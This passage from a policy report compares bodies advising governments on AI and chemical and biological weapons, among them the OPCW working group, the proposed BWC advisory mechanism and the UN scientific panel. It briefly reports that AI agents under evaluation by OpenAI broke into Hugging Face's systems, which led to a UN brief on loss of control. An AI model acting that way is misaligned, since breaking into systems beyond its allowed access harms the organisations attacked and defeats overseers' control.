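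One reason may be that the report contains nothing for ministers to accept or reject. Other governments can also welcome it without committing to anything. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that officials updated in June 2026, names Australia's representative on the advisory panel and summarises the findings.

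The institute's tests may have more influence than British law gives them. If its staff find a way past a model's biological safeguards before release, the company can fix the problem within days, without a minister's decision. But outsiders can't judge how often such fixes matter, and a company is free to ignore results it dislikes.

### From working group to member states at the OPCW

At the OPCW, advice goes through more stages. The working group on AI reported to the Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the board exists so that the Director-General can give specialised advice to member states. He can change how his staff work, but only the states can approve the budget or amend the treaty. Directors-general have usually sent the states a written response to the board's reports, though the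 treaty doesn't require one.

The working group's report is dated 3 March 2026, and the OPCW publicised it on 11 March, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. At an OPCW Executive Council meeting the same day, Germany's deputy representative welcomed the report, its 16 recommendations, and new posts for an AI adviser and a biochemistry adviser (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026).

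The OPCW almost certainly decided to create the AI post before the group's report recommended hiring AI specialists, because international organisations rarely create posts in eight days. The group might still have influenced the decision informally, because OPCW staff worked with its members throughout 2025. The organisation was interested in AI before the group started work. In October 2024, it and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty. Participants discussed the technology's benefits as well as its risks, according to the OPCW (2025).

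Some recommendations continue projects that the OPCW had already begun. The one on detecting chemicals, for example, suggests using the results of the OPCW's own AI Research Challenge. Carrying out these recommendations would show that the report helped to keep the work going, but it would be weaker evidence of influence than starting a new project. Creating the proposed list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software would be a better test, since it would require the OPCW to do something unfamiliar.

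Funding is another obstacle, because new work must be paid for from the budget that member states approve or from voluntary contributions, which are often small. In the week of the March meeting, the OPCW announced nearly €200,000 from Japan, €83,000 from South Korea and €15,000 from the Philippines, all for other activities. A secure chatbot, virtual-reality training and a system to digitise states' declarations would have to compete for such contributions.

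The treaty does set deadlines for one kind of decision, changes to the lists of controlled chemicals. After a member state proposes a change, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and member states have another 90 days to object. If the council favours the change and no state objects, it takes effect 180 days after approval, so the whole process takes about 14 months at most. If a state does object, the annual conference of all members decides. The experts can't start this process themselves, so if an OPCW search with AI revealed a dangerous gap in the lists, a government would still have to propose the change.

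### Still no permanent advisers on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no standing scientific advisory body. It has depended on temporary expert panels and occasional papers from national delegations (International Science Council, 2025). This favours countries with many scientists of their own. A delegation from a small country may have no independent way to judge another government's claim that AI can or can't design a virus.

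At the Biological Weapons Convention's (BWC) 2022 review conference, member states decided to develop a mechanism to "review and assess scientific and technological developments" and advise them, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The working group first has to recommend how to set up the mechanism.

In 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to test how a permanent expert body might work, using AI as the subject. AI was a good choice because it changes quickly and brings both benefits and risks, so the experts faced the kind of disagreement that a permanent body would face. But a trial with invited scientists can't show whether governments would agree on the body's members or pay attention to what those members said.

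Negotiators have since agreed on much of the design. They plan a large review group open to all member states and a smaller reporting committee. This is meant to let every country take part while leaving the detailed work to fewer people, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). The experts would serve in a personal capacity. The review group could set up temporary working groups, as the OPCW does. It would report to member states every year and provide a compilation for the review conference every five years.

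The annual reports would tell member states about advances in AI sooner. In March 2025, the Academies published their finding that no tool could design a new virus. Six months later, King and colleagues announced their AI-designed phages. An annual group could have told member states about the phages in 2026, instead of in 2027 under a five-year schedule.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes how negotiators coloured formally agreed text green and informally agreed text yellow. By the end of the August 2026 session, green and yellow covered 93.5% of the draft. But the group works by consensus, and every agreement is provisional until states accept the whole document, so a dispute over the remaining 6.5% could block the rest.

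Several of these disputes are unrelated to science. The advisory body is part of a package that also includes a new mechanism for international cooperation and assistance. Some states want the package to deal with trade sanctions and refusals to export equipment, which governments have argued about for decades. Other states disagree about verification, and about whether donors outside the convention, such as the EU, may contribute to a fund.

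Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft's direction. The United States also held up the talks in August. It opposed outside donors and was the only delegation not to accept wording on geographical balance among the scientific experts. Negotiators hadn't settled what should happen if an expert failed to declare a conflict of interest.

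The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, apparently referring to the phages. Expert findings have therefore been used in these negotiations to argue for having expert advisers.

The working group holds its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it reaches agreement, the 2027 review conference could set up the body. The chair warned that if the conference only began another process, states might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032. If the group fails, states may have to start again. Guthrie reports that some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of these weapons and which he thinks could also cover scientific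 advice on investigating alleged attacks.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its task is to describe the evidence, including where scientists disagree, without prescribing policy. The members broadly agree with their report, but none has to endorse every point. This rule is looser than the Academies' consensus rule and stricter than that of the *International AI Safety Report*, which nobody has to endorse.

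The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July 2026 that deals with CBRN weapons in only a few sentences. The panel lists the misuse of chemical and biological technology by non-state groups among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It says research shows that AI is steadily reducing the skill needed to make and use engineered biological agents, but that the size of the risk is still unclear. The claim about skill is too strong, because AI made no clear difference to novices' success at the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and the studies with more striking results mostly tested knowledge or written plans. The panel does not assess radiological or nuclear weapons.

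The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, and the panel takes this to also exclude military misuse of chemistry and biology. It can therefore examine how a chatbot might help a terrorist make a poison, but not how AI might help a government's secret weapons programme. Shaw and colleagues' worry at Asilomar was closer to the government programme.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. It released the first in September 2026, on the loss of control over AI agents, after agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The subjects it has suggested for later briefs include child safety, the environment and financial markets, but not CBRN weapons. The list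 is open, and the panel says it will take on tasks that member states set, so governments could ask for a brief on biological misuse. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to its press release.

Some of the same people advise several of these institutions. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and chaired the group that drafted the EU code's technical safeguards. Daniel Privitera, one of the group's vice-chairs, was also a special adviser to him on the 2026 report. Few people have the necessary experience, and the overlap helps the documents use consistent terms. But if these institutions describe a risk in the same way, ministers shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

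### Who has to answer the experts?

| Source of advice | Who receives it | Must they answer? | Schedule | What governments control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters of the EU code | The Commission and a board of national representatives | Yes, they had to assess the code | One code, which can be updated | The Commission chose the drafters |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | No, but an alert allows it to act | Whenever enough members agree | The Commission chooses the members but can't instruct them |
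| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments in general | No | Roughly yearly, with updates | Britain provides the secretariat; the writers control the text |
| OPCW working group | The Director-General, through the advisory board | Not under the treaty, though he usually does | One report after a one-year mandate | The budget and the treaty's lists |
| Proposed body for biological weapons | Member states | No | Yearly, with a five-year compilation | Every state can join the larger group |
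| UN panel | The General Assembly and a UN forum on AI governance | No | Yearly, with briefs in between | Military uses are off limits |

**A duty to respond.** Of the arrangements in the table, only the EU code requires anyone to respond to the experts. Governments could require a response without letting experts make the decisions. British ministers, for example, are expected to reply to parliamentary committee reports within two months, and they often reject the advice. The OPCW's Director-General could state briefly and publicly, for each of the 16 recommendations, whether he accepts it, who will carry it out and by when. Outsiders could then see which ones he had dropped, and why.

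A duty to respond has drawbacks. Officials can write replies that commit them to nothing, and panels might recommend only what they expect a government to accept, since a rejection would look like failure. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no recommendations, so a duty to respond to it would add little unless governments had to say what they planned to do about particular risks.

A body that reports every year doesn't need a minister to decide that the subject is worth studying again. The OPCW's working group was temporary, so any follow-up depends on the advisory board or the staff acting on its first recommendation, which was to keep monitoring AI. But annual reports can be too slow. If a company released a dangerous model a month after one came out, governments would wait 11 months for the next. The UN panel's briefs and the EU panel's alerts help shorten that wait. The UN brief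 came out about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the Academies published their study about 17 months after President Biden ordered it.

Governments often insist on some control over a scientific body before they accept it. This control may make the advice harder to dismiss, because a state that helped choose the experts can't easily call them foreign agents. But it also lets states keep awkward subjects off the agenda, as when the UN excluded military matters.

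Requiring every government to approve the text of each scientific report would do more damage, because a state with a secret programme could block a finding that might expose it. In August the chair of the biological weapons talks set aside the question of how far the new bodies should work by consensus. At a UNIDIR event that week, speakers with experience of other advisory bodies said that recording dissenting views openly could be more useful than forcing agreement. A government could then reject a report's conclusions without being able to stop other governments from reading them.
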